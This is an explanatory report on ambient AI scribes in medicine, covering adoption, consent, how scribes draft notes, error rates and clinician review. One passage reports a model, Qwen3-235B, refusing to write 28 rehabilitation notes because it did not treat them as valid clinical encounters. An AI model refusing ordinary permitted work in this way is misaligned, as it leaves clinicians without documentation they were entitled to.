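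DataSpring's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module*, a supplement to the CAQH Index, reports lower AI use in summer 2025, at nearly 60 per cent of medical plans. The percentages in its breakdown by task are all multiples of one-ninth, which suggests that only nine plans answered. One plan's answer would then move each result by 11 points, so the lower figure does not mean that insurers were abandoning AI. The same plans also answered inconsistently about prior authorisation. When the question listed types of transaction, 44 per cent said they used AI for it, but 78 per cent did when the question listed tasks.

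The newest figures, from summer 2026, come from a survey by Cotiviti and MedCity News, in which 97 per cent of insurers were using or piloting AI and 37 per cent called it a core part of the business (Rosanes, 2026, *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it*). Cotiviti sells services to insurers, and only about 30 of the 70 executives who answered worked for one. Sixty per cent of the insurers also said that employees were using AI tools the company had not authorised, which counts of licences or official projects miss.

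The surveys consistently show that most large insurers now use some form of AI, but they reveal little about how many requests or claims language models process.

### England and Spain

Some British doctors were using AI scribes before the National Health Service (NHS) had a national scheme for choosing these tools. In June 2025 NHS England advised NHS bodies to be cautious about unregulated products. Digital Health's *NHS England launches supplier registry for AI scribing tech* reports that the British Medical Association then told general practitioners (GPs) to pause use unless they had carried out data protection and safety checks.

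Two months later, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,003 GPs across the United Kingdom for *Ambient AI in primary care*. Fourteen per cent used an AI scribe, 39 per cent intended to and 46 per cent had no plans to. Of the 141 users, 86 per cent used Heidi Health. The researchers recruited GPs through a website for doctors, so the sample may over-represent those comfortable with technology.

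NHS England opened a national registry of 19 AI notetaking suppliers in January 2026 (*NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care*, 2026). Suppliers certify for themselves that they meet the criteria. The *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* has since grown to 30 suppliers, but local NHS organisations still make their own checks and decide what to buy. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2026) sets out further help for 2026 and 2027, including templates for business cases and risk assessments. The registry makes buying easier but does not show how many clinicians use the tools.

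Spanish data come closer to measuring actual use because they count visits. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* covers 11.6 million outpatient visits between September 2024 and December 2025. Clinicians used the scribe in 2.3 million (20 per cent) of them. The monthly share rose from 3 per cent at the start to 31 per cent in December 2025, while the number of clinicians using the scribe grew from 45 to about 4,400. Growth had levelled off by then, as the number of users peaked in October and the share of visits in November.

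### Small, rural and independent providers

The hospitals slowest to adopt the tools are mostly small, rural or independent. Critical access hospitals are small, mostly rural hospitals with a special Medicare status. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives the following figures for 2024.

| Hospitals | Using generative AI in the EHR | Planning to within a year |
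|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 39% | 29% |
| Independent | 16% | 15% |
| Urban | 36% | 29% |
| Rural | 25% | 18% |
| Critical access | 24% | 16% |
| EHR from Epic | 49% | 27% |
| EHR from Oracle | 16% | 23% |
| EHR from Meditech | 14% | 34% |
| EHR from CPSI/Evident | 3% | 5% |

These characteristics overlap, so Everson and colleagues also compared otherwise similar hospitals. Being rural or independent then made no clear difference to whether a hospital used generative AI or planned to within a year. Hospitals with Epic as their EHR were still 22 percentage points more likely to be using it or planning to than those with Oracle. A hospital whose EHR company offers a built-in scribe can switch it on, while others may have to find and connect a separate product.

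In the 2025 data, Richwine and colleagues found that belonging to a hospital system raised the likelihood of using generative AI by 16 percentage points after similar adjustments. The 2024 analysis may have hidden this effect because it also adjusted for experience with older predictive AI, which is more common in hospital systems. Hospitals in the most deprived areas were about 5 percentage points less likely to use generative AI than others. Critical access hospitals were less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. Richwine and colleagues think this is partly because an AI scribe depends less on well-organised patient data than a prediction model does.

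Money is part of the explanation. GAO lists cost, technical support and training as obstacles for under-resourced hospitals, clinics and small practices. Yang and Graetz found that, among hospitals with Epic, 68 per cent of those in the top quarter for operating margin had a scribe, compared with 58 per cent of those in the bottom quarter. Ownership mattered much more. Only 29 per cent of the for-profit hospitals had a scribe, compared with 70 per cent of the non-profits, so owners' priorities must matter as well as their means. Richwine and colleagues see the federal Rural Health Transformation Program as a possible source of support for AI in rural hospitals.

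Small medical practices are also behind. In DataSpring's survey, 22 per cent of practices with fewer than five providers used some form of AI in 2025, compared with 34 per cent of larger practices and 58 per cent of hospitals. The hospital figure was 17 per cent a year earlier, and such a large rise probably reflects a small sample as well as real growth.

The British survey shows a similar pattern in a system where patients do not pay to see a GP. Five per cent of GPs in practices with up to 5,000 patients used a scribe, compared with 17 per cent in practices with more than 12,500. Use was also 5 per cent among locums, who fill in temporarily at different practices, and 18 per cent among GP partners, who own and run their practices. Blease and colleagues suggest that autonomy, resources and incentives may explain the differences. Locums usually have to use the software a practice already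 has, whereas partners can choose it.

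## How an ambient scribe turns a conversation into a note

In an ambient scribe, a speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, a second component identifies who was speaking, and an LLM then drafts the note. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard design. The LLM usually has only the transcript to work from, so earlier errors tend to end up in the note.

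### Consent to the recording

The doctor first asks the patient and anyone else in the room for permission to record. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, clinicians asked permission, then started and stopped the recording in the EHR's phone app. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a scribe service to software developers. Its manual, *Ambient documentation*, suggests a short script in which the doctor mentions the recording, explains that an AI company will monitor the visit to help write it up, and asks for consent. AWS leaves it to its customers to get and document that consent.

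Some US states would let a doctor record a conversation with only their own consent, while others require everyone's. Washington is one of the stricter states, and its rule also covers AI tools, according to the Seattle television station KIRO 7. Hospitals there must make the recording obvious. By August 2026 Rhode Island had become the first state with a law specifically for ambient scribes, according to *States Adopt Varied AI Scribe Laws* in the urgent care journal JUCM. Providers there must tell patients about the scribe, let them opt out, and review the note for accuracy.

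Elsewhere, patients have sued under older privacy laws. A class action filed in California in April 2026 alleges that Sutter Health and Memorial Health recorded patients with Abridge without clear notice, according to *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law over the use of Abridge at Allegheny Health Network. In an earlier case against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, the plaintiffs also allege that charts wrongly stated that patients had consented, according to *Sutter and Memorial Care face lawsuit over AI recording of patient visits*, by the email security company Paubox.

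Fewer patients agree to a scribe when they know more about it. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 NYU Langone patients who had already had a visit with a scribe. Given basic information, 82 per cent consented, but only 55 per cent did after learning about the AI features, the data storage and the company's involvement. Lawrence and colleagues cite a much lower refusal rate in practice, below 0.5 per cent at Kaiser Permanente, where patients got a standard notice by sign or word of mouth. One doctor in the study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" The survey respondents, mostly graduates, answered online with no doctor waiting for a reply.

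Patients often hear only the short version. Kaiser's mental health staff must get consent before using Abridge, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), but the explanation leaves out where the recordings go, how long they stay there and who has access. A lawyer quoted in EPIC's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (2026) argues that patients should give this consent separately from other paperwork and be able to withdraw it. (EPIC here is a privacy group, unrelated to the EHR company.)

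A fuller explanation takes time that doctors may not have. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto in autumn 2024 and watched five of them at work. One, at a rural walk-in clinic, needed two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit to explain the scribe to a new patient. Some doctors didn't mention the scribe in sensitive visits and wrote the note themselves. That may be sensible, since 35 per cent of the patients in Lawrence and colleagues' survey said they would hold something back about mental health if a scribe was recording, and 41 per cent about sexual health.

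### From sound to text

Suppose that the woman with back pain agrees to the recording, and that the visit goes like this.

| Line | Speaker | Words spoken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | How long have you had the pain? |
| 2 | Patient | About six weeks. It's just here. |
| 3 | Doctor | So the lower back, on both sides. Any numbness in your legs or feet? |
| 4 | Patient | Not me, no. My husband gets a numb left foot, but he's diabetic. |
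| 5 | Doctor | What have you tried? |
| 6 | Patient | Ibuprofen, and I did physio for four weeks. Neither helped much. |
| 7 | Doctor | Bend forward for me. OK, the pain stops you about halfway. |
| 8 | Patient | Yes, that's as far as I go. |
| 9 | Doctor | I'd like an MRI of your lower back, but we'll have to ask your insurer first. Keep taking the ibuprofen, and come back when we have the result. |
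| 10 | Patient | All right. I hope it's quick, my sister's getting married in June. |

The speech recogniser turns sound into words, often with a time and a confidence score for each. AWS (2025), describing an earlier product called HealthScribe, lists three kinds of error: substituted, added and dropped words. Here the recogniser drops a word from line 6 of the transcript, which now reads "I did physio for weeks". The sentence still makes sense, so a reader has no reason to question it.

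Drug names and doses are the most dangerous words to get wrong. Jaiswal and colleagues point out that the software cannot see the packet the patient is holding. Noise, distance from the microphone and language also affect transcription. In Indian government hospitals, a consultation lasts around two minutes, patients and doctors mix languages within a sentence, staff interrupt, and local brand names may be missing from a Western model's vocabulary. Some products let customers add such names to a list. The AWS service accepts only US English, and a doctor in the NYU study whose patients mostly spoke Spanish had a product that did not support it. Doctors in Toronto who held a visit in another language dictated an account in English afterwards.

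The next component labels each line with its speaker. This is simple in a video call where each person has a separate audio channel, but harder with one phone on a desk and a relative in the room. If the software attributes a patient's words to the doctor, the note can record a complaint as a clinical finding.

Even with correct speaker labels, a scribe can mistake whom a sentence is about. In line 4 the patient is speaking about her husband. One of the Toronto doctors found a wife's sore leg in her husband's note, because the couple had mentioned it during his visit. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe similar mistakes in Hyperscribe, a scribe made by the EHR company Canvas Medical, where several of them work. It recorded a father's psychiatric illness as the patient's own, and clinicians who reviewed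 its notes often found a doctor's personal anecdote in the patient's history. The team rewrote the instructions to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech recogniser that was better at telling voices apart. Complaints about such mix-ups then fell to two, but because the team made both changes at once, it is hard to say which one helped.

### From transcript to draft

The LLM receives the transcript along with instructions for the note. Many products use the SOAP format, which divides a note into subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the doctor finds), assessment and plan. The model may write the whole note at once, or the software may process the transcript first. According to AWS, HealthScribe sorts the dialogue into categories such as small talk, subjective and objective, and identifies medications and conditions. Small talk, such as a mention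 of a sister's wedding, should be dropped at this stage.

The table compares an accurate draft note for the back pain visit with one that contains two faults. In the faulty version, the speech recogniser drops a word, and the LLM attributes the husband's numb foot to the patient when drafting the note.

| Section | Accurate draft | Draft with two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Low back pain on both sides for six weeks. No numbness. Little relief from ibuprofen and four weeks of physiotherapy. | Low back pain on both sides for six weeks. Numbness in left foot. Little relief from ibuprofen and weeks of physiotherapy. |
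| Objective | Pain limits forward bending to about halfway. | Pain limits forward bending to about halfway. |
| Assessment | Low back pain, not improving with treatment. | Low back pain with numbness in left foot, not improving with treatment. |
| Plan | MRI of lumbar spine if insurer approves. Continue ibuprofen. Return when result is available. | MRI of lumbar spine if insurer approves. Continue ibuprofen. Return when result is available. |

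The faulty draft reads just as well as the accurate one. The numbness also appears in the assessment, where it could lead the next clinician to look for a trapped nerve. The patient could be denied her scan because of the missing number if the insurer requires a set period of physiotherapy.

Some omissions, where the draft leaves out relevant content, happen because nobody said the content aloud. The phrase "It's just here" does not include a location, so the draft has one only because the doctor stated it. If the doctor had also tested the patient's reflexes in silence, the draft would not mention them. Fourteen of the 17 Toronto doctors described such gaps. Many learned to narrate their examinations, which some thought patients found reassuring, but they would not say everything aloud. One told a patient that she had a lump that needed investigating, and waited until she had left to write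 down how worrying it looked.

### Templates, past records and orders

Developers must decide how much structure a note should have. A template gives every note the same headings, so a colleague can find the plan quickly, but a heading for neurological findings may lead the model to write some even if none were mentioned. Free text follows the visit more closely but is harder to scan. *Berta* (2026) describes an open-source scribe, developed with emergency doctors in Alberta, that offers templates for a full visit, a narrative or a handover and lets users write their own. Preferences about length also vary. Of 107 comments from Hyperscribe users in late 2025, 18 concerned notes that were either close to a verbatim transcript or too compressed. The team responded by letting clinicians supply their own instructions and examples.

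A format that suits one specialty can fail in another. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), researchers applied a prompt written for primary care to 45 rehabilitation sessions. One model, Qwen3-235B, refused to write 28 of the notes because it did not classify the transcripts as valid clinical encounters. A refusal is easier to notice than a note with the wrong emphasis. Companies now sell specialty versions. AWS's HealthScribe covered general medicine and orthopaedics in 2023, and AWS's current service lists 22 specialties. HealthScribe also has a template for therapists, with headings for goal, intervention, response, progress and plan. The Peterson Health Technology Institute describes a cancer product that takes account of the patient's history of the disease, and a version adapted for a children's hospital.

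A better model may improve notes more than better instructions do. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, scoring the notes against criteria that clinicians had written for each case. Several rounds of changes to the prompts and structure left the median score at about 84 per cent. It rose to about 95 per cent when newer models replaced the old ones.

The scribe can also draw on the patient's past record. Without it, a note can miss what doctor and patient both take for granted. One Toronto doctor discussed weight loss and nutrition with a woman who had metastatic cancer, and the scribe's note did not mention the cancer. But a model that has the record can present old information as though it had come up that day. Hyperscribe handles this by giving only basic facts about the patient to the stage that works out details such as a drug and its dose, and adding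 the full chart at the last stage. Another risk is that data from one patient's chart ends up in another's. Shah and colleagues list one such case, with no clear cause, among the problems that needed longer investigation.

Some scribes also prepare orders and codes. Hyperscribe translates spoken diagnoses and drugs into standard codes, then creates entries such as a prescription or a new condition on the patient's problem list. Software like this could prepare the MRI order from line 9 of the dialogue. Hyperscribe can create only certain kinds of entry, which limits what can go wrong, but a mistaken prescription can do more direct harm than a mistaken sentence in a note. Hyperscribe also works in short segments during the visit, and later remarks can change earlier entries. Most of the products the Toronto doctors used wrote the note after the visit. Some doctors who could see a live transcript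 found it distracting and interrupted the conversation to correct it.

### Checking, signing and filing

The draft goes to the clinician, often within a minute. Early scribes first sent it to a human reviewer at the company, but newer ones skip that step. Some products, including Abridge and the AWS services, link sentences in the draft to the parts of the transcript that support them.

In the back pain note, a doctor who follows the link from "Numbness in left foot" will reach line 4 of the transcript and see that the patient was talking about her husband. The link from "weeks of physiotherapy" leads to line 6, which also has "for weeks", so the sentence appears to be correct. The doctor can recover the missing "four" only from the audio or from memory. Links also don't help with omissions, because information left out of the note has no link. AWS adds that the links are AI output and can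 be wrong.

All 17 Toronto doctors described some burden from correcting drafts. Several noticed during a visit that they would need to fix something, then had to remember it until they had time, sometimes at the end of the day. One could not tell whether the software had invented a detail or she had not heard the patient say it. Some said they remembered less about patients when they had not written the notes themselves. These doctors were using 2024 products, and most had used a scribe for less than six months, but doctors will still need to remember the visit even with better software.

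Doctors can edit the text directly or give the scribe an instruction, such as correcting the patient's gender throughout. They also add things they chose not to say during the visit. By signing the note, the clinician takes responsibility for it. When Lawrence and colleagues asked patients who was responsible for medical errors linked to a scribe, 64 per cent named the physician, 24 per cent the company and 11 per cent the hospital.

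In a product built into the EHR, the text goes straight into the record. Most of the products in the Toronto study were not connected to the EHR, so the doctor has to transfer the note by hand and might put it in the wrong chart.

### Keeping or deleting the audio

The product and the contract determine what happens to the recording after that. AWS says HealthScribe keeps neither the audio it receives nor the text it produces. AWS's newer service writes the transcript and note to storage that the customer controls. Other companies keep more. The product team told a doctor in the NYU study that the recordings would be stored for up to a year and that the team would study transcripts to improve the technology. Van Alstin reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that a November 2026 class action accused Dayton Children's Hospital in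 Ohio of letting Abridge take recordings offsite to improve its products. Lawrence and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the patients they surveyed did not want the company to have their data at all.

Patients may not be able to get the recording. In 2026 a trial judge in Washington state ruled that they had no right to it because it serves administrative purposes and is comparable to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The ruling was one of the first on the question, and courts elsewhere may disagree.

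Deleting the audio protects patients against leaks and uses they never agreed to, but it removes the evidence needed to check the note. GAO warns that providers may be unable to assess a tool's accuracy independently if it stores no recordings or transcripts. Checking the note against the transcript alone would catch the husband's numb foot but not the missing "four". A hospital could keep the audio for a few weeks and check a sample of notes against it. It would have to explain this to patients, and the NYU survey suggests that some who would have agreed after a shorter explanation would refuse.

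## Errors in AI-written notes, and whether clinicians catch them

The faulty note on the woman with back pain left out a word and attributed one of her husband's symptoms to her. AI-drafted notes can contain other kinds of error. The examples below come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which tested three unnamed commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with real patients.

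| Error | In the consultation | In the draft note |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard word | The doctor prescribed Cetraben, a skin cream | Cetirizine, an allergy tablet |
| Wrong person | The patient's grandmother had cancer | The patient's mother had cancer |
| Hallucination | Doctor and patient spoke by telephone | Findings from a physical examination |
| Omission | The doctor told the patient it looked like gastroenteritis | Advice for the illness but no diagnosis |
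| Wrong negation | The patient had inflamed knees, with swelling and redness | Patient denies swelling and redness |
| False certainty | The patient still had to book a heart tracing (ECG) | ECG performed in clinic today |

Studies define these categories differently. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, count a wrong negation as a type of hallucination, while Fox and colleagues classify it as wrong output. Some errors fit no category. In one consultation the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as the treatment given.

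The strangest errors are the easiest to catch. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic where the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. A doctor is much less likely to notice cetirizine wrongly included in a list of medicines. The clinic also found that after a patient mentioned having had cancer, a cardiologist's draft note included advice to continue chemotherapy.

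### From sentences to notes

Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes on mock primary care consultations, testing 18 variations of the instructions and workflow on 25 consultations each. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They labelled 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes as hallucinated (1.47 per cent) and 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts as wrongly left out (3.45 per cent). They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Hallucinations were more often major (84, or 44 per cent) than omissions were (286, or 17 per cent), but there were more major omissions in total because omissions were more common.

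These averages mix good and bad versions of the software. One set of instructions led to 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions in 25 notes. A revised set, which among other things told the model to include important negative findings and to write "unknown" where information was missing, cut these to 1 and 10. When the model first had to extract a list of facts and then write the note from it, major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions to 47. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a scribe, and they used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the figures are weak evidence about current products.

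A doctor who signs notes needs to know how often a note contains a hallucination. If a note has 40 sentences and each has an independent 1.47 per cent chance of containing one, the chance that all 40 are clean is 0.9853 to the power of 40, or about 0.55, so about 45 per cent of notes would have at least one hallucination. Major hallucinations affected 0.65 per cent of sentences, so by the same calculation about 23 per cent of notes would have at least one.

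This calculation assumes that a mistake in one sentence does not make a mistake in the next more likely. In practice, a noisy recording or a mislabelled speaker can spoil several sentences of the same note. If hallucinated sentences always came in groups of three, the same sentence rate would affect no more than 20 per cent of notes. Fox and colleagues' data show some clustering of this kind. They found, at a low estimate, 265 distinct errors in 565 notes. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 37 per cent of the notes would have had at least one, but only 31 per cent did.

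*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how physicians at UC Davis Health in California rated AI drafts of notes from their own visits. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 volunteers used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them, usually within hours of the visit. They reported omissions in 18 per cent of the assessed notes, hallucinations in 11.5 per cent, and details wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3 per cent. In 5.3 per cent they found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as an instruction to take aspirin that the doctor had not given. These are probably undercounts, because a physician who has forgotten a detail will not notice that the note omits it.

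*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, relied on physicians' impressions of errors. Users of two scribes, DAX and Nabla, noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with averages of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. There was one mild adverse event in about 15,000 visits with a scribe. This is somewhat reassuring about common harms, but the harm from a wrong allergy or a missing diagnosis might appear only years later, at another hospital.

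### How the counting method changes the result

Fox and colleagues measured how much an error rate depends on the reviewer. Claude Opus 5 searched the 565 notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled any disagreement. Only 618 remained, and 31.3 per cent of the notes had at least one. The share falls to 24.8 per cent when invented names, sexes and dates are excluded, some of which a scribe connected to the EHR could have looked up. One physician upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and another upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

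The researchers then applied different review standards to the same 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes.

| Reviewer | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, told to refute if it could | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, told to refute if it could | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a tiebreaker | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

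The same notes can thus have an error rate of 28 or 97 per cent, depending on how strictly errors are counted. The strict figure is probably too low, because the physicians also saw a few possible errors that the models had rejected (nine in one sample and four in the other) and judged all of them genuine. But the physicians accepted almost everything they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree.

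Review standards also affect which kind of error seems most common. Omissions make up between 54 and 86 per cent of errors in the human-reviewed studies that Fox and colleagues compare, but only 23 per cent in their own study, partly because their AI reviewers rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note. The share of notes with an omission is similar in the two 2026 studies, at 15.4 per cent for Fox and colleagues and 18 per cent for Taylor and colleagues.

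*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, finds hallucination rates in the literature ranging from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. Companies also choose their own standards. Fox and colleagues cite one that advertised capturing 90.2 per cent of relevant information, but counted a missing item as a failure only if it was major or critical. The published rates of two products may therefore be based on different definitions, which would make them hard for a hospital to compare.

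### Ontario's procurement test

Ontario is one of the few governments to have published results from an official test of AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. All 20 products it later approved had made errors, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

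Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made up information, including blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody had mentioned, and a finding of no masses. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, and six did so in both. Two recordings are too few to rank the products or estimate an error rate. The test may also overstate their accuracy, because the companies generated the notes themselves and could have run each recording several times before choosing a note to submit.

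The errors had little effect on which products won approval. Accuracy counted for 4 per cent of the score and a company's presence in Ontario for 30 per cent, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still pass. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy, security and bias controls more weight.

According to CP24 (2026), the responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, answered that doctors make the final decisions on matters such as prescribing. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. Both positions depend on doctors catching the errors, but the approved scribes did not have to make doctors confirm they had read the note.

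### Notes that clinicians write themselves

Clinicians make documentation errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite a study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. The two best versions of their own software had fewer omissions, at 3.4 and 2.2 per note including minor ones, but different reviewers did the counting. Notes that Tortus AI's clinical team wrote from the same kind of transcript contained fewer omissions than GPT-4's notes but slightly more hallucinations.

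Other comparisons have had different results. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study of the scribe company Suki's product, specialists wrote their own notes on 97 recorded visits. Reviewers found hallucinations in 31 per cent of the AI notes and 20 per cent of the specialists' notes. Because the rate was so high even for physicians, Fox and colleagues suspect that the figures partly reflect the standard the reviewers used. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from the same outpatient appointments. The scribe's notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe's notes were better organised and more thorough, while the clinicians' were slightly more accurate.

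In the largest of these tests, clinicians wrote better notes than AI scribes. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, recorded five simulated primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, according to UW Medicine (2026), and epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale. Two of the visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The Hospitalist reports that the AI scribes struggled most with noise and masks.

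The clinicians in that test worked from recordings, not at the end of a full day of appointments, so their notes may have been better than usual. The reliability of the rating scale is also questionable. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note on the original version of the scale barely correlated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). It is unclear whether a busy doctor's own notes are better or worse than a scribe's drafts. Those drafts go into the record only after a clinician has corrected, or at least signed, them.

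### How much clinicians correct

Doctors edit most drafts, but usually only a little. In the UC Davis pilot, the scribe company had edit data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 15 per cent of the notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent across physicians.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how carefully clinicians check notes. Correcting "weeks of physiotherapy" to "four weeks of physiotherapy" adds one word, while a doctor who dislikes the scribe's style can rewrite half the note and leave a wrong dose in it. A draft may go unedited because it needs no changes or because nobody read it. If the unedited notes had serious errors at the same rate as the drafts that physicians assessed, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. Physicians presumably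 left the best drafts alone, which would lower that number, but edited notes can also retain serious errors.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. AI scribes seem likely to encourage it, since most drafts are good and the next patient is waiting. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop held by the MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. A more accurate scribe may therefore improve safety less than its error rate suggests. If a new version makes half as many errors, but doctors catch 60 per cent of them instead of 80, just as many reach the record.

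None of these studies measured how many errors doctors catch when they sign notes. Fox and colleagues examined only drafts, and Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to look for errors, which involves closer reading than routine signing. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe as long as someone examined each note, but they were auditing themselves. Fox and colleagues call a study of what reviewers catch the obvious next step. Researchers could do this by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many remain in the signed notes.

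Clinicians don't catch every error. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter.

Checking a note against the full transcript could also take longer than the scribe saves. GAO cites a study in which scribes saved clinicians two minutes per appointment. A 15-minute conversation at 150 words a minute produces a 2,250-word transcript, which would take about nine minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The doctor can read a 400-word note alone in under two minutes, but then has to check it from memory. The two minutes saved presumably already account for whatever checking those clinicians did, so more careful checking would reduce the saving.

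A compromise is to read some parts of the note more closely than others. Fox and colleagues recommend five:

- allergies and medicines, including doses
- any physical examination
- the patient's name and sex, unless the EHR supplies them
- the diagnosis the doctor gave the patient
- plans that the note presents as already carried out

In the back pain note, this would probably catch the error about the husband's numb foot, because it appeared in the assessment. It would probably miss the omitted "four".

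### Linked evidence and automatic checks

Some scribes link the note to the transcript, which saves time when a doctor already doubts a sentence. But most hallucinations are plausible enough that the doctor may never click the link. As the back pain example showed, the links also don't reveal omissions or transcription errors.

Alternatively, a second LLM can compare the whole note with the transcript and flag problems. This works fairly well for unsupported statements. In one test that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements in summaries of hospital stays. Omissions are much harder to find. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to Fox and colleagues' study, tested AI checkers on notes with known faults. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the checkers scored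 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the fault was a missing fact.

Omissions are harder for a model to detect than unsupported statements, because it has to work out what the note should have included rather than just look for support in the transcript. The companion paper made this easier by having the model list the facts in the conversation and look for each one in the note. Asgari and colleagues' notes had got worse when they were drafted from such a list, but the companion paper used the list only for checking. One version caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the clean ones. Another version, which used a single prompt for the whole procedure, caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent.

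If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission (the UC Davis rate), the more sensitive version would flag about 66 of them and miss 114. It would also flag about 51 notes with nothing missing, so more than four in ten of its warnings would be false. Performance in a clinic could differ because the researchers had removed known facts from the test notes. A hospital would also have to readjust the threshold for its own product. Like the links, these checkers miss errors already in the transcript.

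Automatic checking may be more useful for auditing a product than for approving individual notes. Fox and colleagues spent about 94 cents per note on model calls for their 565 notes. NHS England already requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and audit their own notes. To audit notes as Fox and colleagues did, a hospital would have to keep its transcripts and sign an agreement with each model provider before sending the transcripts for checking.

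### Liability for a signed note

Experts interviewed for *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) said clinicians are responsible for the notes they sign, whether or not they used AI to write them. Brady found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe by September 2026. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, cautioned that this "doesn't mean there are zero".

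A malpractice claim in the United States generally has to show that care fell below the accepted standard and harmed the patient. Fox and colleagues found an error that could lead to such a claim. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. If the doctor signed that note, a colleague treating the patient for a heart attack might withhold aspirin. A court would then probably have to decide whether a reasonably careful doctor would have caught the error before signing, but there is little evidence on which errors careful doctors catch.

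The recording could settle what the patient said, but it would also prove that the doctor had missed the error. If the hospital has deleted it, the patient has to dispute a signed medical record from memory. Software can also log edits, as it did at UC Davis, and a lawyer could use the log to argue that the doctor had signed without reading. Ontario's Auditor General recommended that AI scribes require clinicians to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed to study whether this is feasible. A confirmation box would make responsibility clearer, but a doctor could tick it without reading the note.

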